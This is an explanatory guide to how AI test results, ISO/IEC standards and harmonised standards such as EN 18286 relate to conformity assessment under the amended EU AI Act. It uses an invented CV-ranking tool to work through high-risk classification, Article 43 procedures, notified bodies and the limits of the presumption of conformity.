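# Using AI test results to show compliance with ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act

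## What a test result, a standard and a legal declaration each establish

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act bans a few practices, barely regulates most AI software, and applies its full product requirements to systems it calls high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, if Annex III lists that use (examples are hiring, credit scoring and border control). It can also be high-risk because of its role in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

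Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must ensure that it undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

Engineers were measuring AI systems long before the Act existed. Assurance testing means measuring a system's behaviour to support a claim about its quality or safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards on AI, including how to test it and how an organisation should manage it. So a provider may well have test results and an ISO/IEC certificate when it starts its conformity assessment, and it then has to work out how much of the Act they cover.

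The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, moving the main deadlines and some of the provisions. For instance, the permission to process sensitive personal data for bias checks used to be Article 10(5) and is now Article 4a. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the current wording and numbering.

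### The example: a CV-ranking tool

A hypothetical company sells employers a tool that ranks CVs. An employer uploads the applications for a vacancy, the tool scores each one, and recruiters read the highest-scoring applications first. The company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The tool is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Commission worries that nobody can reliably find out why an AI system reached a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was treated unfairly.

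To test the tool, the provider takes 2,000 past applications that it was not trained on. A panel of recruiters reads each one and labels it "interview" or "do not interview". The tool scores the same applications, and a fixed cut-off converts each score into one of the two labels. The provider counts a result as correct when it matches the panel's label, which happens for 1,840 applications, or 92%. These numbers, like the company, are invented.

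### Three kinds of statement

"92% correct on this test set" is a measurement that anybody who runs the test can make, whether they are the provider's engineers, an outside laboratory or a sceptical customer. It covers one version of the tool, and engineers often test only that version's model, the trained component that turns a CV into a score. They leave out the rest of the system, which includes the file reader, the cut-off and the screen the recruiter sees. If the file reader garbles two-column CVs, a test that feeds clean text straight to the model will miss the problem, even though the 92% figure is true.

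The figure also measures how closely the tool agrees with a panel, which does not establish that it finds good employees. Article 3 of the Act defines performance as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, so a new marketing claim can widen it even if the software stays the same. If a brochure offers the tool for hiring nurses and lorry drivers as well as office staff, but all 2,000 applications were for office jobs, the test covers only part of the purpose against which an authority will judge the tool.

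A wrong measurement has little consequence under the Act while it stays in the laboratory, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. This changes once the provider copies the number into a document that the Act requires. The instructions for use must give the tool's level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to be correct. Supplying false figures to an authority that has asked for information is a separate offence. The amended penalty rules, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces, allow fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

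A standard is a published document in which a standards body sets out requirements or methods that experts have agreed on. A company can declare its own conformity with a standard, or pay a certification body to audit it and issue a certificate. The subject of the claim depends on the standard. Some standards concern a product and some a test method. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which a company governs its AI work. In principle, a company could hold a valid 42001 certificate and still sell a CV-ranking tool with poor accuracy.

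If a claim of conformity to a standard turns out to be false, the certification body can withdraw the certificate, and customers who relied on it may be able to sue under their contracts. The Act does not require anyone to follow a standard. Article 17 lets companies apply the relevant standards only in part, but they must document what they do instead. Following a standard brings a legal advantage, the presumption of conformity, only if the standard is harmonised. European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the standards take legal effect once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that falsely claims to follow one does not get the presumption.

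The EU declaration of conformity is the legal statement, and only the provider has a duty to make it. Under Article 47, the provider must sign a declaration for each high-risk system stating that it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years (European Commission, *Article 47*). Annex V lists what the declaration must contain, including a statement that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility" (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*). If an outside laboratory made a mistake in producing the 92% result, the provider may have a dispute with the laboratory, but it is still responsible to the authorities for the tool.

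A declaration is false if the system fails even one requirement. A tool built without any means of recording events fails Article 12, even if it really does agree with the panel 92% of the time.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system does not conform must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Fines for non-compliance are heavier than those for misleading answers. INNOQ's *Article 99*, an unofficial summary, puts the maximum for breaching most obligations at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Strictly, the fine is for breaching a duty, such as by selling a system that does not comply, and the false declaration matters mainly because it makes a named company responsible for that duty.

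### The product-safety model behind the Act

The AI Act copies an arrangement that the EU has used for decades, in much the same form, to regulate lifts, toys, pressure equipment and many medical devices. Legislators write only the essential requirements, in general terms, and standards bodies supply the technical detail, so legislators need not reopen the law each time the engineering changes. The manufacturer checks the product, sometimes with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the job. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking to indicate that the product conforms to EU law. Authorities do most of their checking on products already on the market.

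Article 15 requires the CV-ranking tool to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. A standard can supply some of the missing detail, such as how to measure the accuracy of a ranking and what to report alongside it. The provider then runs its tests and puts the results into the technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance. It carries out the conformity assessment, which for this kind of tool involves no notified body, and signs the declaration. Because the tool is software, the CE marking is digital and must be easy to reach from the interface or through a machine-readable code. The provider also registers itself and the tool in an EU database before the first sale. After that, an authority can send a reasoned request for proof of conformity at any time.

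The model may not carry over well from lifts to hiring software. Engineers broadly agree on what load a lift cable should hold, but there is no comparable agreement on how to test for respect of fundamental rights, which the Act protects alongside health and safety. The legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, where no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected soon, and one of the grounds it lists is that the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".

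So far the bigger problem has been getting standards at all. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

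### When the requirements start to apply

The requirements do not apply yet, in large part because the standards are missing. The 2026 amendment postponed the dates set in the 2024 text, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

In recital 40 of the amendment, the European Union said it postponed the rules because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and member states were slow to set up their national authorities. It said that keeping the original date would have jeopardised the rules' effective application and risked a significant rise in costs. In recital 2, it added that compliance had already been more burdensome than expected, partly because national arrangements for conformity assessment were also late. The stated aim was to make compliance easier without lowering the level of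 protection.

The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of companies. Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment and declarations, has applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect for now, because the requirements that a provider would declare conformity with do not yet apply to anyone.

Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems sold before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Recital 39, once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A CV-ranking tool that private employers could already buy in 2026 might therefore never have to comply if its provider did not change its design significantly.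 The invented provider plans its first sale for early 2028, so the exemption does not cover its system.

### What the Act requires

The requirements respond to risks that recital 37 of the amendment lists: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders, and a lack of transparency. Under Article 8, providers must meet them in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In one line each:

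- Article 9, risk management: identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand.
- Article 10, data: use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before the system goes on sale, draw up the file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it current.
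- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it can log events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: give deployers clear instructions, including the accuracy they can expect and the known limits.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each, and declare the accuracy in the instructions.
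- Article 17, quality management: run a documented system of procedures that ensures compliance, including procedures for testing.

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the high-risk system, while Article 17 places a duty on its provider. Test results are clearly relevant to Articles 9, 13 and 15, which call for thresholds or declared levels of accuracy, but their relevance to the other articles is less clear. Checking whether a logging function exists is mostly a matter of inspection, and whether a tired recruiter will ever overrule the ranking depends on people who were not part of the 2,000-application test. The provider of the CV-ranking tool can report 92% agreement with a panel, but the declaration it must sign in early 2028 covers far more than that. It needs to establish which legal requirements such a result can satisfy and what other evidence the rest require.

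## Finding the conformity assessment procedure that applies

The provider of the CV-ranking tool needs to know who will examine its evidence before it decides what to collect. For some high-risk systems, nobody outside the company looks at the evidence before the first sale, while for others a notified body reads the whole file and can ask for the training data and run its own tests. To find out which applies, a provider checks whether its system is high-risk under Article 6, then looks up that type of system in Article 43, which specifies the procedure and who carries it out.

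### Is the system high-risk?

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk based on the uses listed in Annex III. Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third party to assess the product.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes with examples. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They also predate the final text of the 2026 amendment. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

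A provider cannot take a system out of Annex III by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what the system is for. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not remove it from Annex III either if the provider's examples and sales materials promote those uses.

There is an exemption in Article 6(3), for Annex III systems that do only a modest job. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

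- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

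The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In its view, a system that scores or ranks items does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparation. A provider cannot split a system into small modules and exempt each one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Article 6(3) also excludes from the exemption any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in the EU database, though the amendment shortened the registration form.

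For products, most of the difficulty lies in the term "safety component". The Act defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

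The narrowing therefore excludes fewer systems than it first appears to. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, it is a safety component. An AI system that only learns when a household likes the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill. The provider therefore has to analyse how the system could fail as well as its stated purpose. However, Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so a convenience feature that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone probably no longer counts as a safety component.

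The other condition for products is that their own law requires a third-party assessment. Under the new Article 6(1c), this condition is not met if the law requires the assessment solely because of, say, radio interference that does not affect health or safety. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the third party by applying harmonised standards, and the Commission says that AI in those products is still high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. It points out that Article 43(3) sets conditions for using that option with high-risk systems, which would be pointless if using it stopped a system from being high-risk.

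Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, object to how the Act borrows its risk classes from product laws. Legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind, so a product can stay outside the high-risk class even if adding AI makes it considerably more dangerous. For example, they note that EU device law exempts most custom-made medical devices from third-party assessment, even some in its highest risk class. AI used as a safety component in the exempt devices is therefore not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements.

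### Which branch of Article 43 applies?

Once a provider knows that its system is high-risk, it can usually find the procedure from the reason why.

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (hiring, credit, education and others) | Internal control, Annex VI | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), with harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
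| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, now including machinery | The product law alone | Whoever that law names |
| Systems under the AI Office that need a third-party assessment | The third-party procedure that Article 43 assigns | A notified body acting for the Commission |

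Most Annex III uses fall in the first row. For these, the provider does the assessment itself, whether or not it follows a harmonised standard. The delay in producing standards therefore makes the provider's work harder but does not change the procedure.

The rules differ for biometric systems, which a provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If these do not exist, or if the provider has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body. The choice of standards therefore determines who can do the assessment, as well as whether the provider gets the legal protection that harmonised standards give. If a biometric system that police, immigration or asylum authorities will put into service needs a third-party assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body under Article 43(1).

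For products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Most of these laws use modules from a common set labelled A to H. In module A the manufacturer checks its own product, while in module H a notified body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system.

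Jacobs and colleagues found that, before the amendment, some of these procedures did not cover the provider's quality management. An assessor could pass an AI system without asking how the provider would notice if it got worse after the sale. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment added a check on quality management but dropped the parts of Annex VII that let a notified body inspect data and test the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could then approve the organisation without examining the AI. The final Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and keeps the powers over data, tests and models.

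If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, the amended Article 43(3) preserves that option. But the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, so nobody can use the option until those exist. When a product falls under both Section A and Annex III, the procedure in the product law takes priority. Some of the AI Act's requirements may also stop applying to particular products, because Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

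Section B covers products such as vehicles and aircraft, to which the AI Act hardly applies directly. The amendment moved machinery there from Section A, so guides written before July 2026, including the one by Jacobs and colleagues, list it in the wrong section. AI in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the manufacturer's duties will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that reflect those in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the harmonised standards written for the AI Act also gets the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

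The last row of the table concerns the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the amended Article 75(1), it also supervises AI systems built on such a model when the same company or group makes both. Exceptions include systems related to Annex I products and systems that police forces provide. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

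Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the pre-market assessment of these systems if they are high-risk and require third-party assessment. It must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. This rule will probably matter mostly for biometric systems, since hiring, credit and the other uses in points 2 to 8 do not require third-party assessment. If a company built a CV-ranking tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the tool after the sale, but the company would still carry out the conformity assessment itself.

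### What the provider verifies under Annex VI

Annex VI is very short. As reproduced in DATUREX's *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, it asks a provider to do three things.

First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. For the CV-ranking tool, this means comparing the company's written procedures, including those for testing and data management, with the list in that article. A procedure for approving new versions of the tool is weak evidence if the engineers have never followed it.

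Next, the provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Section 2. The evidence includes the 92% agreement with the recruiters' panel and everything the provider has on logging, oversight, data and the other requirements. Annex VI does not prescribe any particular test, but if the documentation has no evidence on a requirement, the provider has no basis for concluding that the system meets it.

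Finally, the provider verifies that the design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, are consistent with the documentation. Suppose the documentation describes a model trained on applications from six countries, but an engineer later removed two countries because their data were poor. The 92% figure may still be right, but the documentation no longer describes the tool accurately, and the provider has to correct it before signing.

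Under Annex VI, nobody issues a certificate, and no outsider has to read the technical documentation before the system is sold. Jacobs and colleagues criticise the procedure because it requires only one assessment of the quality management system, with no later audits like those in Annex VII. They consider this a serious omission for systems whose behaviour can change or is hard to predict. An authority can still ask for the documentation after the sale, so the provider would be wise to write it for a sceptical reader.

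### What a notified body can do under Annex VII

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not filed the same application with another. It submits the technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and the AI system against the requirements in Section 2.

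The notified body can check the provider's test results itself. Point 4.3 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its work, remotely if appropriate. An assessor could use this access to check whether some test images were also in the training set, which would make the reported accuracy too high.

Point 4.4 lets the body demand more evidence or tests. If a provider had tested a face-identification system only on well-lit photographs, the body could ask for results on night-time camera footage. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

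Under point 4.5, the body can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), only if this is necessary to assess conformity and the body has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. A provider that supplies thorough tests and good access to its data is therefore less likely to have to give the body access to its model.

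The body then issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying for a new assessment, which could be very expensive just before a launch. After approval, the body audits the quality management system periodically. It may also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and retest certified systems.

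Annex VII does not specify which tests are needed or how many are enough. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, says a forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, will list the types of evidence an assessor needs for each requirement. Until then, two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

### Which notified bodies may assess a system

Before a testing company can issue certificates under the Act, a national notifying authority must verify its competence and independence, then notify the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that only bodies that have been through this procedure may assess conformity under the Act.

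The designation covers only certain kinds of system, which the new Annex XIV identifies by code. The codes come in three groups:

- AIP codes stand for the product laws in Section A of Annex I. AIP 0111, for example, covers medical devices.
- AIB codes stand for biometric systems: 0201 for remote identification, 0202 for categorisation and 0203 for emotion recognition.
- AIH codes stand for the underlying technology. AIH 0204 covers machine learning on images and video, AIH 0301 covers generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models, and AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

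According to recital 43 of the amendment, the combination should ensure that a body is fully competent for the systems it assesses. A body may know medical devices well but have no experience with generative AI. A provider whose device uses a language model to write reports should therefore look for a body with both AIH 0301 and the medical device code. Hiring and credit scoring have no code because no notified body assesses those systems under the Act.

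Bodies that already assess products under Section A laws can temporarily assess the AI in those products too, but only if an authority has already checked, as part of their existing notification, that they meet certain AI Act conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would end about six months before manufacturers of Annex I products have to comply with the requirements, on 2 August 2028. However, Article 43(3) sets a deadline for bodies to apply and does not say that the power then ends, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for a decision could continue.

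It is also unclear how many bodies member states had designated under the Act by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 35* page says the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the bodies and the activities each may carry out. A provider should check a body's codes on that list before signing a contract. Providers may not have much choice at first. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states have been slow even to appoint the authorities that designate the bodies. To speed up designation, the amendment lets bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a product law submit a single application, where the product law provides for one.

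### Three systems and their procedures

The CV-ranking tool, which falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, is the simplest case. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the draft guidelines count such tools as high-risk when the scores are the main input to the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a system can also be high-risk if it heavily influences who advances, even when a recruiter formally decides. The tool can have that influence even if recruiters make up their own minds, because it determines which applications they read first. The Article 6(3) exemption is not available because scoring a person's suitability for a job from their CV is profiling. The provider therefore follows Annex VI and carries out the conformity assessment itself.

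A hypothetical system that compares faces in a stadium crowd with photographs of banned supporters falls under point 1 of Annex III because it identifies people at a distance. (A gate that only confirms that a ticket holder is who they claim to be would fall outside that point.) The provider can choose between Annex VI and Annex VII if harmonised standards for all the requirements are available in time and it applies them in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which should hold AIB 0201 for remote identification and AIH 0204 for image processing. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, it applies to the Commission, and a notified body carries out the assessment on the Commission's behalf. Even after the assessment, the stadium may use the system only if data protection law and the Act's own prohibitions allow it.

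The third system, software that looks for tumours in medical scans, is itself a medical device, so whether it is high-risk depends on whether device law requires a notified body. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, basic Class I devices don't need one, but Class I devices that are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments do. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* puts the practical threshold at roughly Class IIa and above, plus most in vitro diagnostics. If the tumour software is in Class IIa, it is high-risk. The manufacturer then follows the device procedure, and its notified body checks the AI Act requirements in the same assessment. The manufacturer should ask the notified body now whether it meets the conditions for the interim power and when it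 will apply for AIP 0111.

### What goes wrong when a provider picks the wrong branch

Article 16 requires the provider to put the system through the conformity assessment that applies under Article 43. A provider that skips this assessment or uses the wrong procedure is in breach, even if test results show that the system works perfectly.

Suppose the stadium provider applies harmonised standards on accuracy and logging, leaves out the one on data quality, and assesses itself under Annex VI. It wasn't entitled to use that procedure, so the system hasn't had the assessment the law requires, even though its declaration of conformity looks the same as any other. The provider will have to stop selling the system and apply to a notified body, possibly joining a queue, and it risks a fine. If the body then finds that the training data are inadequate, the provider must retrain the model and start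 again.

Using a notified body with the wrong codes has much the same result. A certificate from a body competent only for medical devices does not show that a face-identification system complies, however careful the assessment was.

A provider can also wrongly decide that its system is exempt under Article 6(3) and skip conformity assessment. Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority evaluate such a system, require the provider to bring it into compliance, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The provider would then have to produce a risk management file and technical documentation for a product that customers already have, and it may not have kept the data it used to test the first version.

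Too much assessment is a less serious mistake than too little. If the CV-ranking company pays a notified body for an Annex VII certificate, the certificate has no legal standing, because Article 43(2) assigns the tool to internal control. The assessor's report might still be good evidence, and some employers might like to see it, but the company must carry out the Annex VI procedure itself and reach its own conclusion on every requirement.

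## Checking which standards give legal protection

The CV-ranking company carries out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside it will confirm before the first sale that its evidence is good enough. Harmonised standards can remove some of that uncertainty. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers it. The Commission cited the first standard for the Act in October 2026. That standard covers the provider's quality management but not how well a tool ranks CVs.

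### From request to citation

The procedure comes from Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, and begins with a formal request from the European Commission. For AI, the Commission made its first request in 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and replaced it in 2025. The new request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, quality management under Article 17, and conformity assessment under Article 43. The Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

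CEN and CENELEC, which received the request, are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards in working groups of experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is implemented. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 the Commission also reviewed all the drafts at once and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

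When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anybody can comment through a national standards body. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* identifies 17 partner and liaison organisations that can also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Normally the national members then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

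A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. The Commission first assesses the text with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should be consistent with the legislation without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that other people can reproduce. If satisfied, the Commission adopts an implementing decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. This citation brings the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

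### The limits of the presumption

Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that" a standard covers the requirements. A provider can check this coverage in Annex ZA, which European standards bodies add to harmonised standards. Its table lists provisions of the law next to the standard's clauses that address them.

For example, a cited standard on logging might have a table that links clause 5 to Article 12(1), which requires a system to record events automatically, but has no entry for the part of Article 12(2) about logs that help a provider monitor its system after the sale. A company that follows clause 5 gets the presumption of conformity for Article 12(1) and needs its own evidence for the rest. The presumption comes only from following normative clauses, which a user must satisfy to claim conformity, and not from following the advice in an informative note.

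The standard must also cover the type of system being assessed. A standard that covers only image classifiers gives no legal protection for a system that ranks CVs, even if its accuracy measures would work equally well for both.

A provider that receives a reasoned request from an authority has to demonstrate that its system meets the requirement. If the presumption of conformity applies, the provider can do this by showing that it followed the standard, and the authority then has to produce evidence that the system fails the requirement anyway.

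Suppose the Commission had cited an accuracy standard and the CV-ranking company had followed every clause. An authority then uploads 500 two-column CVs, and the file reader garbles most of them. The company would start with the presumption of conformity, but these results could well overturn it, and the company would then have to correct the tool. Since the company followed the standard, the fault may lie in the standard. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the causes of non-compliance that an authority may have to report to the Commission.

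The Act also has two narrow presumptions of conformity that don't depend on a harmonised standard. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which requires data to take account of the setting where customers will use the system, if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. A system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 that the certificate covers.

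### What an uncited ISO/IEC standard is worth

An ISO/IEC standard that the Commission has not cited gives no presumption of conformity, but it can still be good evidence. Under Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail in the technical documentation how the system meets the requirements, and list the other standards it used.

The company could, for example, use ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for assessing how well machine-learning models classify, to measure its 92% agreement with the recruiters' panel. An authority would then know how the company counted errors and could repeat the calculation. But the company would still have to explain why the method suits a tool that ranks applications and why 92% is an appropriate level of accuracy. The authority could disagree on either point without rebutting a presumption of conformity.

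The prefix "EN ISO/IEC" means that CEN and CENELEC have adopted an ISO/IEC standard as a European one, as they did with EN ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks. Adoption alone does not give a presumption of conformity, because the standard must also be cited under the AI Act.

The European Commission considered citing existing international standards, which would have been quicker than writing new ones. It assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, could cover the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. It told the Ombudsman that the standard could not, citing "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and in the purposes of their management systems.

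In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means the effect of uncertainty, which a company naturally relates to its own objectives. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If the CV-ranking tool unfairly rejects older applicants, a company using the first definition might ask mainly whether it could lose customers or face lawsuits. Under the Act, it has to start from the harm to the applicants.

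The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) argued in a 2024 brief that standards for the Act should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while existing international work concentrates on risks to organisations. The JRC also wanted requirements for the AI system itself that are precise enough to check. Many ISO/IEC documents on AI instead give guidance that each organisation adapts to its own circumstances.

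BSI (2026), the British national standards body, compared the duties in Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. According to its comparison, neither standard covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities and notified bodies.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be useful evidence, but a company that holds one may still have to show how it complies with each duty in Article 17.

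### EN 18286 and the problem of Article 17

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as specifying requirements and giving guidance for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

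Some companies may have believed they had protection earlier. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, said the standard provided presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet cited the standard, so a company that followed it had good evidence of compliance but no such presumption. A news item on CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), by contrast, said citation was expected later in the year.

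A provider should read the Decision alongside the standard, because the Commission can cite a standard with a restriction, such as excluding a clause from the presumption. Someone who has only a copy of the standard from a national body may not know about the restriction.

It is also unclear what presumption EN 18286 can give. Article 40(1) refers to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which covers Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives no presumption of compliance with Article 17, even to a provider that follows the standard fully. Recital 4 of the European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC supports this reading, because it ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15.

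The Commission has nevertheless acted as though a standard could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Its request for standards included one on quality management. When it explained to the Ombudsman why it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, it presented the question as whether that standard could give this presumption. According to Smith, the drafters designed EN 18286 to address Article 17 comprehensively, so its clauses correspond to a Section 3 duty and an Annex ZA table can link them to that duty. But neither an annex to a standard nor an implementing decision can extend Article 40. If the literal reading is right, the citation of EN 18286 gives much less legal protection than its publishers have promised.

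The mismatch also appears in the Commission's checklist. One criterion is that a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. This suits a standard on accuracy but fits one on quality management poorly, because quality management is about how a company works.

Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and it may never get a suitable case. Market surveillance authorities will probably be reluctant to challenge a provider for following a standard that the Commission assessed and cited for this purpose. The CV-ranking company would still be wise to document which clause of EN 18286 covers which point of Article 17, and to keep records showing that its staff follow the procedures. It can then defend its quality management system whether or not the presumption applies.

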